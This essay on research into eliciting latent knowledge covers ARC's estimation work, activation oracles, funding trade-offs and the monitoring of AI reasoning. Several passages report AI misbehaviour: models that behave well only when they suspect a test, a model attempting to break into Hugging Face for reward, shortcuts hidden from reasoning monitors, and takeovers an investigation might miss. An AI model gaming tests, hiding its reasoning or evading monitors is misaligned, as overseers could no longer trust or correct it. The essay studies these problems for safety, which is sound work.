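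The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made less progress on its theory of anomaly detection than it expected. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC split the plan into defining explanations, finding them, and checking whether a particular case falls under one. It expected significant progress on the definition and the checking within six months, and considered finding explanations the main technical risk. Checking now seems furthest away. An ARC researcher writes that nobody has managed to turn the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that it has mostly been set aside for now, although many colleagues remain optimistic.

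David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center, which has publicised his criticisms on its website, doubted that anyone could separate normal reasons from abnormal ones. If a robber sent nanobots and the vault's AI shot them down with nanobots of its own, the diamond would stay in the vault for a reason that never occurred in the trusted cases, so the detector might raise a false alarm. The detector might also miss a betrayal, because a model that behaves well only to gain power later could turn on its owners for the same reason that it had always obeyed them.

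ARC proposed telling tampering from harmless novelties by deleting half the steps of a plan and checking whether two cameras still agree. If the plan was to fool both cameras, one may now show a diamond and the other an empty pedestal. If it was an honest defence, the diamond may be stolen, but the cameras will still agree. Matolcsi pointed out that this test fails when the robber attacks the cameras too, because half a defence would then protect only some of them and the honest plan would look like tampering.

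### Estimating without samples

The Alignment Research Center also looked for a use of explanations that didn't require defining "normal", and chose to estimate the probability of events too rare to turn up in tests. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares ways of estimating how often a language model would produce a particular, very unlikely word. According to the summary of a later talk, *Low probability estimation*, methods that used the model's internals beat naive sampling, and the team then turned to simpler networks.

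In 2025 this work led to the goal that now organises research at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC's *Competing with sampling* starts from a simple plan for making a model safe. Developers build a detector *C* that gives 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. They then search for inputs on which the model *M* causes catastrophes, and train *M* to cause fewer. For this they need the average of *C(M(x))* over many inputs *x*, which is the probability of a catastrophe. If catastrophes are rare, running the model on random inputs will almost never produce one.

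Knowing how the system works could greatly reduce the number of samples needed for the estimate. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who didn't know about the conditions would need about 10¹⁸ samples to estimate it, whereas knowing them would make it possible to estimate each probability separately, with about three million samples in all.

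The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that explanations can always do at least as well as samples. For any network architecture *M*, it holds that there is an estimator *G* with the following property. However the network's weights *θ* are set, there is an explanation *π*, not much longer than *θ* itself, with which *G* can estimate the network's average output so that, for any tolerance *ε*:

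- *G* takes about as long as running the network on 1/*ε*² random inputs.
- Its squared error is at most *ε*² times the variance of the network's output, which is the error that this many samples would give.
- *G* is mechanistic, which means that it derives the estimate from the structure of the network and never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

As stated, this would be trivial to satisfy, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore requires *G* to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same network. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but says its researchers agree on what counts as mechanistic well enough for the principle to guide their work.

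The explanations don't have to make sense to people, since only an algorithm will use them. One might be as large as the network and just as hard to read. But an explanation is only practical if developers can find it. ARC hopes to build it up during training, using about as much compute as the training itself.

### A thousand numbers below 2³⁰

An example from number theory shows what ARC means by mechanistic. Each whole number is assigned +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. So 10 = 2 × 5 gets +1, and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 gets −1. The task is to estimate the average of these values over all the numbers up to 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion.

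Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers at random and finds 520 with +1 and 480 with −1, so that the values add up to 40. (These counts are invented.) The sampling estimate is

40 / 1,000 = 0.04.

A mechanistic estimator starts from the assumption that +1 and −1 are equally common and that the value for one number reveals nothing about the others. Before any checking, its estimate is zero. The 1,000 checked values then count only for themselves, and the estimate becomes

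40 / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.00000004.

If the assumption is right, the values behave like coin flips, and the true average is typically about 1/√(2³⁰), or 0.00003, away from zero. The mechanistic estimate will therefore be off by roughly that much. The sampling estimate will typically be off by about 1/√1,000, or 0.03, a thousand times worse.

The same method can fail badly. If every number were +1, sampling would give the correct average of 1, while the mechanistic estimate would be about 0.0000009. ARC accepts this but argues that there would then be some reason why every value is +1, and that the estimator should give the right answer once someone supplies that reason.

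This caution is useful when a model might be deceptive. An evaluator who sees good behaviour in 1,000 tests usually concludes that the model behaves well in general, but a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would get the same result. A mechanistic estimator would treat the tests as evidence about those 1,000 cases only, and would have to estimate behaviour in other cases from how the model works.

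### Networks that have learned nothing

ARC's main result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are among the simplest neural networks. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed function to each sum, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of MLPs with random weights over random inputs, without running the networks.

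Their method, cumulant propagation, starts with the known averages and variances of the network's inputs. From these it calculates the averages, variances and correlations of the numbers in the next layer, and so on up to the output. It can also track higher-order statistics, which measure how far the numbers depart from a bell curve. Including more of them makes the estimate more accurate but the calculation longer.

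Let *n* be the number of units in each layer of the network. To get a squared error of about *ε*², sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/*ε*². Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm takes time proportional to *n*/*ε*², which is faster by a factor of *n*. The proof covers networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial functions between them, and it requires *ε*² to be at most about 1/*n*². Without the condition on *ε*², they proved only that a basic version of the method matches sampling.

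*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center, reports experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. Its algorithms beat sampling across amounts of compute that differed by a factor of ten million, and sometimes reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They did even better on rare events. With as much compute as *N* samples require, they sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/*N* to within 30%. For a million samples, that would mean events with odds of one in a hundred million. However, the algorithms often took longer to run than sampling, because nobody had optimised them for the hardware.

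These networks are untrained, so they contain no latent knowledge to elicit. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, because every network starts with random weights. The remaining task is to update the explanation at each step of training. Training can make particular high-order statistics important, and the explanation would have to specify which ones to track. ARC has made partial progress on networks with a single very wide hidden layer, where only the weights after that layer are trained.

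### A takeover that no investigation would reveal

Even an estimator that worked on trained networks might miss the flawless theft. The plan in *Competing with sampling* relies on the catastrophe detector, and a model more capable than the detector could fool it. The Alignment Research Center lists this as a separate problem and mostly leaves it out of the post.

In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano explained that the people overseeing a model could ask an estimator for the probability that investigating an incident would find something horribly wrong. This probability would jump when the model began an attempt to take over, though they would never learn from the estimator that the model was "trying" to do so. This would already be a big improvement, because the overseers wouldn't have to carry out the investigation.

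The answer would not jump if the takeover were so thorough that an investigation would find nothing. Christiano suggested asking about a more drastic investigation, in which people shut down every AI at the most revealing moment and then investigate everything. He thought answers to questions like this would achieve most of what ARC wants, but called the method "far from bulletproof". Researchers would eventually have to define a diamond as whatever *causes* certain patterns in people's observations, and Christiano has only partly explained how to do that.

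ARC intended anomaly detection to deal with causes. The researcher who describes it as a low priority also notes that it might distinguish a world that looks good because it is good from one that looks good because somebody has hacked the cameras. ARC has therefore made progress on estimation while postponing the part of its plan meant to catch a theft that the cameras don't show.

### What would have to go right

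ARC's plan to turn the structure of a trained network into advice for an estimator is also stuck, because its researchers don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. Christiano says they can't explain even the simplest trained networks, and that explaining AlgZoo, a collection of small networks trained on simple tasks, would be a huge milestone. One of those networks has only 432 parameters.

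Matolcsi's biggest worry was that some of what a network does has no explanation inside the network. A language model writes "Obama" after "Barack" because of events in the world, which its weights can't explain. Researchers would have to accept such patterns as brute facts. But if they could also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, they would learn nothing about deception. Rewarding deeper explanations could also go wrong. If a model knows that apples fall and that the moon orbits the earth, but not that gravity explains both, the search might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory.

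ARC now proposes to learn about the world from samples, for instance by counting how often people ask for help with homework, but to accept only a mechanistic analysis of the model. An ARC researcher argues that training has shaped the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has shaped the world's data that way unless somebody has deliberately poisoned it. In a reply to Matolcsi, ARC added that "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a preference for simple facts would rule out the claim about the model. ARC has spent little time on this part of the plan and hasn't tested it.

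Christiano says the plan rests on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he considers less likely than not. If ARC fails, he sees a significant chance that it will find out within 6 to 12 months, which runs into 2027. This is a much clearer commitment than ARC's forecast for 2022.

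### Asking only whether the model believes its statement

A narrower question is whether a model believes what it has just said, regardless of its intentions. Researchers can check this for many ordinary facts, but their probes still do poorly on lies that researchers have trained models to tell.

A perfect detector of this kind would catch a chatbot that has worked out that a thief rigged the cameras but says the diamond is safe, even if no human could discover the theft. However, it would not flag a human simulator, so the narrower question leaves out knowledge that is somewhere in the system but isn't used to produce the answer.

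Nobody knows how often that happens in real models. ARC's 2022 list of problems for experimenters includes a related case, in which a character in a story gets a fact wrong. The model may lack the knowledge, or it may have it and predict that the character would be ignorant or lie. Tools that could tell these causes apart would help with both lie detection and anomaly detection.

### Putting activations into words

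Another group of researchers has gone back to something like the original reporter. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. The user's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation, followed by a question such as "Is this statement true?" After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at the placeholder, scaled to the same length:

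*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖.

The training set had about a million examples. In some, the oracle answered questions about the instructions a model had received. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, or predicted the words just before or after the point the activations came from. Researchers can produce unlimited examples of the prediction task without human labels. Training took only about 10 hours on one high-end graphics chip for a model with 8 billion parameters.

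Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that others had trained to keep secrets. The oracles had not been trained on activations from such models. They identified the hidden instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier white-box method, and the secret Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4%. The researchers also tested whether the oracles could recover facts about invented people, such as a favourite food, from activations on a prompt containing only the person's name. The oracles for three open models got about 14% right, up from about 5% without the training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%.

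Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrongly and don't indicate when they are unsure. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce both this problem and the vagueness of the oracles' answers. They replaced much of the training data, used activations from several layers, and increased the strength of the added activations. The score on their own benchmark, where 0 is chance, rose from 0.244 to 0.435. They still describe the gain in capability as marginal and say the oracles frequently make things up.

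Asking the same question repeatedly helps. On a secret-word test, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues asked it each question ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight replies agreed, 94.3% of the kept answers were right, but only 19.4% of the questions got one. An investigator could use such an oracle to find leads, but couldn't take the lack of an answer to mean that a model had no hidden knowledge.

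It is also hard to tell whether an oracle has read a model's thoughts or only its prompt. Activations carry a lot of information about the text a model is processing, so an oracle can reconstruct the text and answer from that. Bauer and colleagues tried to prevent this by having another model split a written chain of reasoning in two and ask about the later part. The questions were meant to be hard to answer from the words of the earlier part, but possible to answer from its activations.

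In the vault example, an oracle that answered by reconstructing the camera footage would be a human simulator, and it would miss the theft that the camera doesn't show. An oracle that always translated what the model knew would be the direct translator that ARC was looking for in 2021. Researchers can easily check the oracle's answers about secrets they planted, but these checks don't cover questions whose answers no person knows.

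### Telling the model how good its overseer is

Christiano and colleagues worried that training on human judgements would teach a reporter to copy human mistakes. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, August 2026) proposes telling the model about the mistakes by including with each training example a description of the evaluator who judged it. Users then give the trained model a description of a better evaluator than any in its training, and hope it will answer to that evaluator's standard.

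In one experiment, researchers trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on political articles written from progressive or conservative points of view. Some copies were trained with labels describing each article's slant. When later asked for unbiased writing, those copies treated paired questions from opposite sides even-handedly 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for copies trained without labels. Shuffled labels gave 49.4%, so the benefit came from the labels' meaning. But the original model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented slightly less than half of the drop caused by the biased articles.

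The other experiment tested for flattery by having a model judge whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. The model earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong sum and *s* points for accepting one, where *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5, so flattery scored higher than the truth when *s* was above 1. A label showed the model how easily the evaluator could be swayed, from 33% to 100% in training. When the label was set to 0% in testing, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong sums on average, compared with 47.9% for models trained without labels. The results were split, though, and three of the nine training runs failed to escape the flattery.

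Applied to the vault, this method might label each case with the number of cameras the overseer had, then ask for answers that would satisfy an overseer who misses nothing. A model that took this description literally would report the flawless theft. Another model might answer as if for an ordinary person with a great many cameras, who would still be fooled. Both models would fit all the training data, so the theorem by Friedl and colleagues on feedback that depends only on behaviour still applies. Harris and colleagues discuss a similar worry, that a model will discount a description of an evaluator who could not plausibly exist. They are unsure how serious this is, and claim only that their method improves on ordinary training.

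The experiments can test whether a model extrapolates to better oversight than it was trained with. They don't test extrapolation to oversight that nobody can supply, because anyone can check one-digit addition. A harder test would use questions that the evaluators used in training get wrong and only the experimenters can answer.

### Progress or a change of subject?

| Question | What researchers can check | Reported result | What it leaves out | Would complete success catch the flawless theft? |
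|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the diamond appear for the normal reason? | Whether a detector flags planted triggers and quirks | Johnston and colleagues: good on some tasks, but no detector works on all | A definition of "normal" | Yes, if the trusted cases contain no tampering |
| How often would the network do something catastrophic? | Accuracy compared with sampling at equal cost | Wu and colleagues: faster by a factor of *n* on random networks | Harm that no investigation would reveal | Not without a further step |
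| Does the model believe its statement? | Consistency across settings; implanted beliefs | Cooney and colleagues: balanced accuracy of 0.65 for the best probe on trained lies | Knowledge not used in the answer | Only if the part that answers uses the knowledge |
| What do these activations mean? | Recovery of planted secrets | Karvonen and colleagues: 59% against 52%, and 21% against 4% | Questions nobody can answer | Only if the oracle translates and doesn't simulate a person |
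| What would satisfy a better evaluator? | Behaviour under labels absent from training | Harris and colleagues: wrong sums accepted fell from 47.9% to 21.6% | Oversight nobody can supply | Only if the model takes the description literally |

ARC's history is the best evidence that a new question can make a hard problem tractable. ARC introduced cumulant propagation in 2022, but it then had no standard for deciding whether an estimate was good enough. Its researchers say they discovered the details behind their best results only because they had set out to beat sampling. The new goal also lets other people contribute. ARC can ask one academic to study transformers and another to study a problem from physics, and it has opened a public contest to improve its algorithms for random MLPs. In the 2022 contest, newcomers mostly rediscovered ideas ARC already had. Now entrants can measure whether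 they have improved on existing work, so extra labour is more likely to produce some progress.

A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that the progress is on a different problem. The measured gains are on untrained networks, which have no latent knowledge to elicit. To detect the flawless theft, ARC would still have to explain trained networks, handle real-world data, and then work out how to refer to the causes of what people observe. The 2021 approach of training a reporter ran into the last of these difficulties almost at once. Work on the other questions in the table can be applied to real language models much sooner, but it would detect the theft only if a condition holds that its tests don't check.

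The sceptic is right that the hard part has remained through every change of question so far, which suggests that ARC's wording didn't create it. But ARC's new question puts the difficulties in order, and the next one can be tested. If the reframing is working, ARC should soon be able to explain a small trained network well enough to beat sampling on it. If ARC keeps adding new types of random network and never explains a trained one, that would support the sceptic's reading.

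## Do the objections justify spending little?

Funders have to decide before anyone knows whether ARC can explain a trained network, or whether a detector that finds planted secrets will work on a model that hides something without being trained to. The objections are reasons to expect failure, but a project that will probably fail can still be the best use of a grant, depending on what success would be worth and what else the money could do.

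### What the next grant buys

The 80,000 Hours framework multiplies importance, tractability and neglectedness to estimate the good that one *extra* dollar would do. A field's past results matter only as evidence of what that dollar would achieve, and they can mislead in either direction. ARC's 2022 contest mostly brought in ideas ARC already had, so another contest on the same terms would probably have been poor value. But a grant for better-labelled test models might still be very good value, because every team building detectors could use them. A field with an excellent record may already have solved its easy problems, so extra money may do less there than its record suggests.

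A low chance of success doesn't by itself justify spending little either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe grant is certain to cut some risk by 0.01 percentage points, while a gamble has a 10% chance of cutting it by 0.3 points and otherwise achieves nothing. On average, the gamble cuts the risk by 0.03 points, three times as much as the safe grant.

A funder who makes ten such gambles has a 65% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.9¹⁰), if the gambles are independent. If all ten rest on the same assumption, they may all fail together, and that chance could be little better than 10%.

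### From 20% to 19.6%

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano guesses that ARC's work over the next few years would cut the risk of an AI takeover (AI systems permanently escaping human control) by a couple of per cent. If the risk were 20%, for example, a 2% cut would bring it down to 19.6%, a drop of 0.4 percentage points.

Let *p* be the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals, which Christiano puts at about 10%, and let *R* be the total risk of takeover. Then

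*p* × *R* × *k* = 0.10 × 0.20 × *k* = 0.004, so *k* = 0.2.

Here *k* is the fraction of the total risk that ARC's success would remove, multiplied by the probability that nobody else would have done the same work in time. For instance, if success would halve the risk and there was a 60% chance that others would have done the work in time anyway, *k* would be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Christiano doesn't give these two numbers, but he says that success would cut the risk by a lot and that ARC working on the problem now makes success significantly more likely.

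Christiano's 0.4 points also include smaller ways in which ARC might help. If those account for a quarter of the total, the main goal contributes 0.3 points and *k* is only 0.15.

The multiplication also assumes that ARC is as likely to succeed when the danger is great as when it is small. That may be too generous, because ARC may be more likely to succeed when the danger is small. If superhuman AI takes longer to arrive, ARC has more time to finish its work, but everyone else also has more time to reduce the risk.

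The result depends heavily on the inputs. Only the top row below uses Christiano's:

| Who is estimating | *p* | *R* | *k* | Cut in risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 10% | 20% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Someone who thinks success much less likely | 2% | 20% | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Someone who thinks takeover less likely | 10% | 5% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Someone who thinks success would change little | 10% | 20% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
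| Someone who halves every input | 5% | 10% | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| A thorough sceptic | 1% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

Funding ARC is the wrong choice if the same people and money would reduce the risk by more elsewhere. Suppose they could reduce it by 0.1 percentage points on another safety project. With the other inputs at Christiano's values, ARC is the better choice if its chance of success is above 0.001 / (0.20 × 0.2) = 2.5%. Varying *k* or the total risk instead gives thresholds of 0.05 and 5%. So a critic who gives ARC a 1% chance should fund the other project and one who gives it 5% should fund ARC, even though both would say that ARC will almost certainly fail.

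The case for funding this research has to be that it compares well with other safety work, because almost any safety project looks good compared with doing nothing. If an AI takeover would kill all eight billion people, reducing its probability by 0.4 percentage points would save 32 million lives on average. Even if the research were a thousand times less likely to succeed, it would still save 32,000 lives on average.

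Christiano's figure also covers everything ARC does, so it is an average. If ARC spent $30 million over the period, again an invented number, it would buy about 0.013 points per million dollars. If another $10 million raised the chance of success only from 10% to 11%, it would buy 0.04 points, or 0.004 per million, less than a third of the average. A donor could accept all of Christiano's estimates and still conclude that ARC has enough money, or that it needs good researchers more than cash.

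Readers of the post also raised doubts that belong in the calculation. One reader thought that whether a model serves people's purposes depends on what they meant, the circumstances and the consequences, none of which is in the network's weights. If so, a complete explanation of the computation would leave much of the problem unsolved, which lowers *k*. Another reader pointed out that a compact explanation of how an AI performs some feat could help people build AIs that do it more efficiently. If that speeds up the development of dangerous systems, funders have to subtract the harm from the benefit.

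### What each objection recommends

Most of the objections are about how to spend money on ELK, and don't imply that the total should be small:

| Objection | What a funder should do if it is right |
|---|---|
| No proposal survives the worst case | Fund theory in stages and stop if it stalls |
| Human feedback alone can't guarantee honesty | Stop buying labels for cases people already judge correctly |
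| Nobody has sure labels for what a model believes | Pay for ground truth before paying for more detectors |
| Test scores mislead | Pay for hidden tests and for people who attack popular methods |
| The work is hard to publish | Change what researchers get rewarded for |
| The methods will fail on the systems that matter | Spend less and move the money elsewhere |

Only the objection in the last row is a reason to spend little overall, because if it is right, even work that succeeds on its own terms won't help. If missing labels are holding up every team at once, a grant that supplies them is unusually valuable, so the ground-truth objection is a reason to fund labelling, even if it makes a funder unwilling to back detectors that nobody can properly score. EleutherAI suspects that current labelling methods make it hard, and perhaps impossible, to build datasets of lies that can be proven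 only by looking at the model's internals. Building more detectors wouldn't solve that problem. Marks thinks the work is tractable, at least for plain factual claims, so a labelling project could begin with those.

Money in stages suits projects that can discover early that they are failing. Take a three-year project that costs $1 million a year and has a 10% chance of success. Suppose half of the failures become obvious after a year, and the funder then stops. The project continues with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, so its expected cost is

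$1 million + 0.55 × $2 million = $2.1 million,

instead of $3 million, with the same chance of success. Each million now buys a 4.8% chance, up from 3.3%.

The funder saves this money only if it can recognise failure and is willing to act on it. ARC has made this easier by choosing a goal it could clearly fail to meet, and Christiano writes that ARC is prepared to abandon a method that doesn't scale as well as training does. The funder and researchers could agree in advance on which trained network ARC should be able to explain and by when, because without such a test a team can always report a better understanding of the problem as progress.

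Changing incentives takes more than offering prizes. *Aletheia's Quest* paid prizes down to tenth place for entries that beat all four of the organisers' baselines, with extra prizes for weekly leaders and scientific novelty. Even so, only three teams submitted entries in the first week. The teams hardly spoke to one another, and EleutherAI learned more from one short exchange with SAIN afterwards than from two weeks of mostly isolated work. EleutherAI suggested rounds of about two weeks, with the winners disclosing their methods after each so that others could build on them, which might produce more research for the same prize money.

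### The case for working on something else

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made one of the strongest arguments for the last row of the table in a 2022 post about plans that miss the hard part of alignment. He expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. A reporter trained alongside the AI would be useful until then but could fail at that point.

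Soares gives several reasons. The AI's new abilities might not come from gradient descent, just as humanity's technical knowledge accumulated in its culture rather than its genes. Developers who had planned to retrain the AI in response to the reporter's warnings might then be unable to correct it quickly. The AI might also start thinking in concepts that the reporter can't follow. Soares compares this to scientists scanning mammals' brains throughout their evolution. They learn to read the visual cortex and do well until one species invents language and starts thinking about topology. A reporter that did keep up would have to be extremely capable itself, so its developers would need some way to keep it honest too.

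Christiano replied that this was too vague to act on. ARC's researchers write down specific ways a model might gain abilities, such as searching for strategies internally, reasoning about how to think better, or continuing to learn by trial and error after release. They then ask whether a proposed method would still work in each case. Christiano had found real problems but no dealbreaker. ARC also planned to update the reporter after every small step of training, so that the model would never change much between updates. Another reader objected that describing the danger precisely might be the hard part, and that researchers who work only on failures they can describe will overlook the rest.

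Neither side had experimental evidence. Soares's argument gives a funder reason to lower their estimate of the chance that a reporter would still work when it mattered, but no way to tell by how much. It also applies to most of the alternatives. Soares raised similar doubts about training AIs to be truthful and about interpretability, though the post endorses putting more effort into interpretability. The plan Soares credited with attacking the central problem was John Wentworth's research into whether different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts. That question is close to ARC's problem of ontology mismatch, so a donor persuaded by Soares might move money within the subject instead of leaving it.

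Steven Byrnes of the Astera Institute wrote a post called *Why I'm not working on {debate, RRM, ELK, natural abstractions}*, where RRM stands for recursive reward modelling, another proposal for supervising capable AI. He thinks the real danger will come from systems built on actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which one part chooses what to do and another learns to predict how well it will turn out. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he predicts a shift to "brain-like AGI" much bigger than the one that produced today's language models. According to Liron Shapira's introduction to an interview, *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Byrnes thinks language models will level off before they become truly dangerous and puts the chance of doom at 90%.

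On this view the stakes are enormous, but a lie detector for chatbots barely reduces the risk. With *R* at 90%, *p* at 10% and *k* at 0.01, the formula gives a risk reduction of 0.09 percentage points, less than a quarter of Christiano's figure despite the much higher risk. But this counts more against detectors built for language models than against ARC's theory, which aims at methods that don't depend on the details of one training algorithm. Recent events also make an early levelling-off less likely. In 2026 an AI model tried to break into Hugging Face to earn reward, and Christiano expects the remaining changes before superhuman AI to be, if anything, smaller than those of the past ten years.

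Advocates of reading models' written reasoning have a more practical case. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls AI systems that "think" in human language a unique opportunity for safety, because people can check the reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. Its many signatories include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. A company can already have another model read this reasoning, without a theory of belief or access to the network's internals. When the monitoring model catches something, the evidence is in plain language that a manager can understand.

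In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that developers could push existing methods much harder, and called this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. Christiano sees only a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before broadly superhuman AI arrives. If they don't, a takeover could still happen because developers applied good methods badly.

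This can change the result of the calculation. Suppose that 12 of the 20 points of risk come from developers failing to properly use methods that would have worked. A project with a 50% chance of removing a tenth of those 12 points is worth 0.6 points, 50% more than ARC's 0.4. The split and the project are invented, but they fit Christiano's general picture and show how someone could share it and still choose to improve monitoring.

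### Why Christiano thinks the work is undervalued

Christiano answers that most alignment researchers are already working on existing methods, which may fail together. He sorts most current research into shaping how models generalise from their training, preventing harm through monitoring and control, and detecting misalignment. If sufficiently capable models always end up doing whatever training rewards, however developers set up that training, every attempt to shape their behaviour could fail at once. Monitoring and control would fail once people could no longer recognise a malicious action even when someone pointed it out. Developers could still detect the misalignment, but they might have no good response to it.

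A method that doesn't share these weaknesses is worth more to a funder who already supports the others, just as ten independent gambles are safer than ten linked ones. It is also worth more because few people work on it. Suppose 1,000 people work on existing methods and 20 on the kind of explanations ARC wants. One more person increases the larger effort by 0.1% and the smaller one by 5%. For that person to do as much good working on existing methods, a 1% increase in effort there would have to do 50 times as much good as a 1% increase in the smaller effort.

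Few people may work on a problem, though, because others have examined it and judged it hopeless, and that judgement is also evidence. Commenters on Christiano's post disagreed widely. One called ARC's focus on models' internals the most tractable alignment strategy in the field, and another was "pretty confident that this will fail". A more detailed critic saw little progress in any of Christiano's categories and thought most of what companies call alignment consists of building training exercises that reward good behaviour. According to this critic, recent cybersecurity incidents had occurred at roughly similar rates in all companies' models, although the companies had invested very different amounts in alignment. If that is right, moving money away from existing methods would set back alignment less than their supporters believe.

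Christiano also thinks the work has to start early. Better monitoring might give researchers extra months or years, but they would spend much of that time dealing with immediate threats, which would make it hard to start on a theory that takes years to develop.

### Cheaper experiments

The price of research labour fell sharply in 2026. Using coding agents, two researchers at EleutherAI tried around 290 detectors in a month, nearly five per person per day, on 27 kinds of test data. They worked separately so that they wouldn't settle on the same idea too early, but each could have agents inspect and reuse the other's findings.

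Luck explains little here, although with so many attempts some will look good by chance. If 290 useless detectors each judged 400 transcripts, half of them lies, we would expect the best to reach an AUROC of only about 0.58. EleutherAI's detectors reached about 0.9 on the harder validation set. The more serious danger is that agents will find a shortcut that works on every available test, such as checking facts the judge knows, and improve it very efficiently.

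Cheap AI labour therefore raises the return on some grants much more than on others. Agents can quickly improve a detector if they have a score to optimise, but they can't tell whether the labels used for scoring reflect what a model believes. When detectors cost almost nothing to build, a lack of good labels and hidden tests holds up progress more than before, so a funder should shift money towards producing them. ARC expects to benefit from cheap AI labour too. Its researchers already use AI extensively, and *Returning to ARC* advertises for someone to lead the automation of its work.

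It is often sensible for funders to delay routine experiments that next year's AI could do for less money. Christiano doubts that this holds for theory, because AI systems asked for new concepts may keep producing "slop", polished work that looks good in the short term but leads nowhere. People would then have to check that work during the busiest period of all. Waiting would also leave AI-run research without the tests it needs, which people have to build first.

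### Models that suspect a test

Safety testing assumes that a model behaves in tests much as it does in use, and this is becoming harder to believe. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. Opus 4.6 disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The 80% and 96% figures don't form a trend, because considering the possibility of a test is weaker than correctly identifying one.

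An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does, and evaluators give it 200 tasks:

| Share of tests the model suspects | Expected incidents | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | About 1 in 28,000 |
| 80% | 2 | 13% |
| 96% | 0.4 | 67% |

In the bottom row, a perfect record is the most likely result, although the model is as dangerous as before. Real models may not behave so differently when they suspect a test, but evaluators who see only good behaviour can't easily tell whether they do.

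Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that more capable models will probably be better at hiding suspicions that they are being tested. Evaluators who can read a model's written reasoning mainly look for such suspicions there, but *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a Claude Mythos model that behaved as if it recognised a test and showed no sign of this in its reasoning.

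This strengthens the case for ELK. A model's belief that it is being tested is latent knowledge that nobody had to plant. Researchers know whether they are running a test, but they would still have to show that the model had noticed, for instance by giving it realistic and unrealistic versions of the same task and comparing its behavior. A method that could reliably detect this belief would make every other safety test easier to interpret.

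ELK methods are also harder to validate when models suspect they are being tested. If that suspicion changes how they lie, a detector might do well in tests and badly in ordinary use. Funders should therefore ask for tests that closely resemble ordinary use, which cost more than tests built from trivia questions.

### Less candid reasoning

Reading a model's reasoning is the cheapest alternative to ELK, but it works only while models write down what they are doing. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how Google accidentally made a model less open about its shortcuts. During one training run, Google mistakenly applied a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which would have looked like a success to anyone who read only the reasoning. But the share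 of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Training a model against a detector can teach it to evade the detector rather than stop the behaviour.

Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. That policy costs little and protects a useful source of evidence, so it should come before almost any research grant. It may not be enough, though. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracked the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent. In the AI Security Institute's pre-release model tests, many of those properties were weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

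The better a company can tell what a model believes by reading its reasoning, the less it needs ELK today. If models' reasoning becomes less candid, ELK methods will be more valuable, but they could also be harder to develop. Cooney and colleagues verified what their thirteen model organisms believed by reading the models' reasoning, which would not work on a future model that left its beliefs out of that text. If candid reasoning is going to become rarer, researchers should use it now to build labelled test sets.
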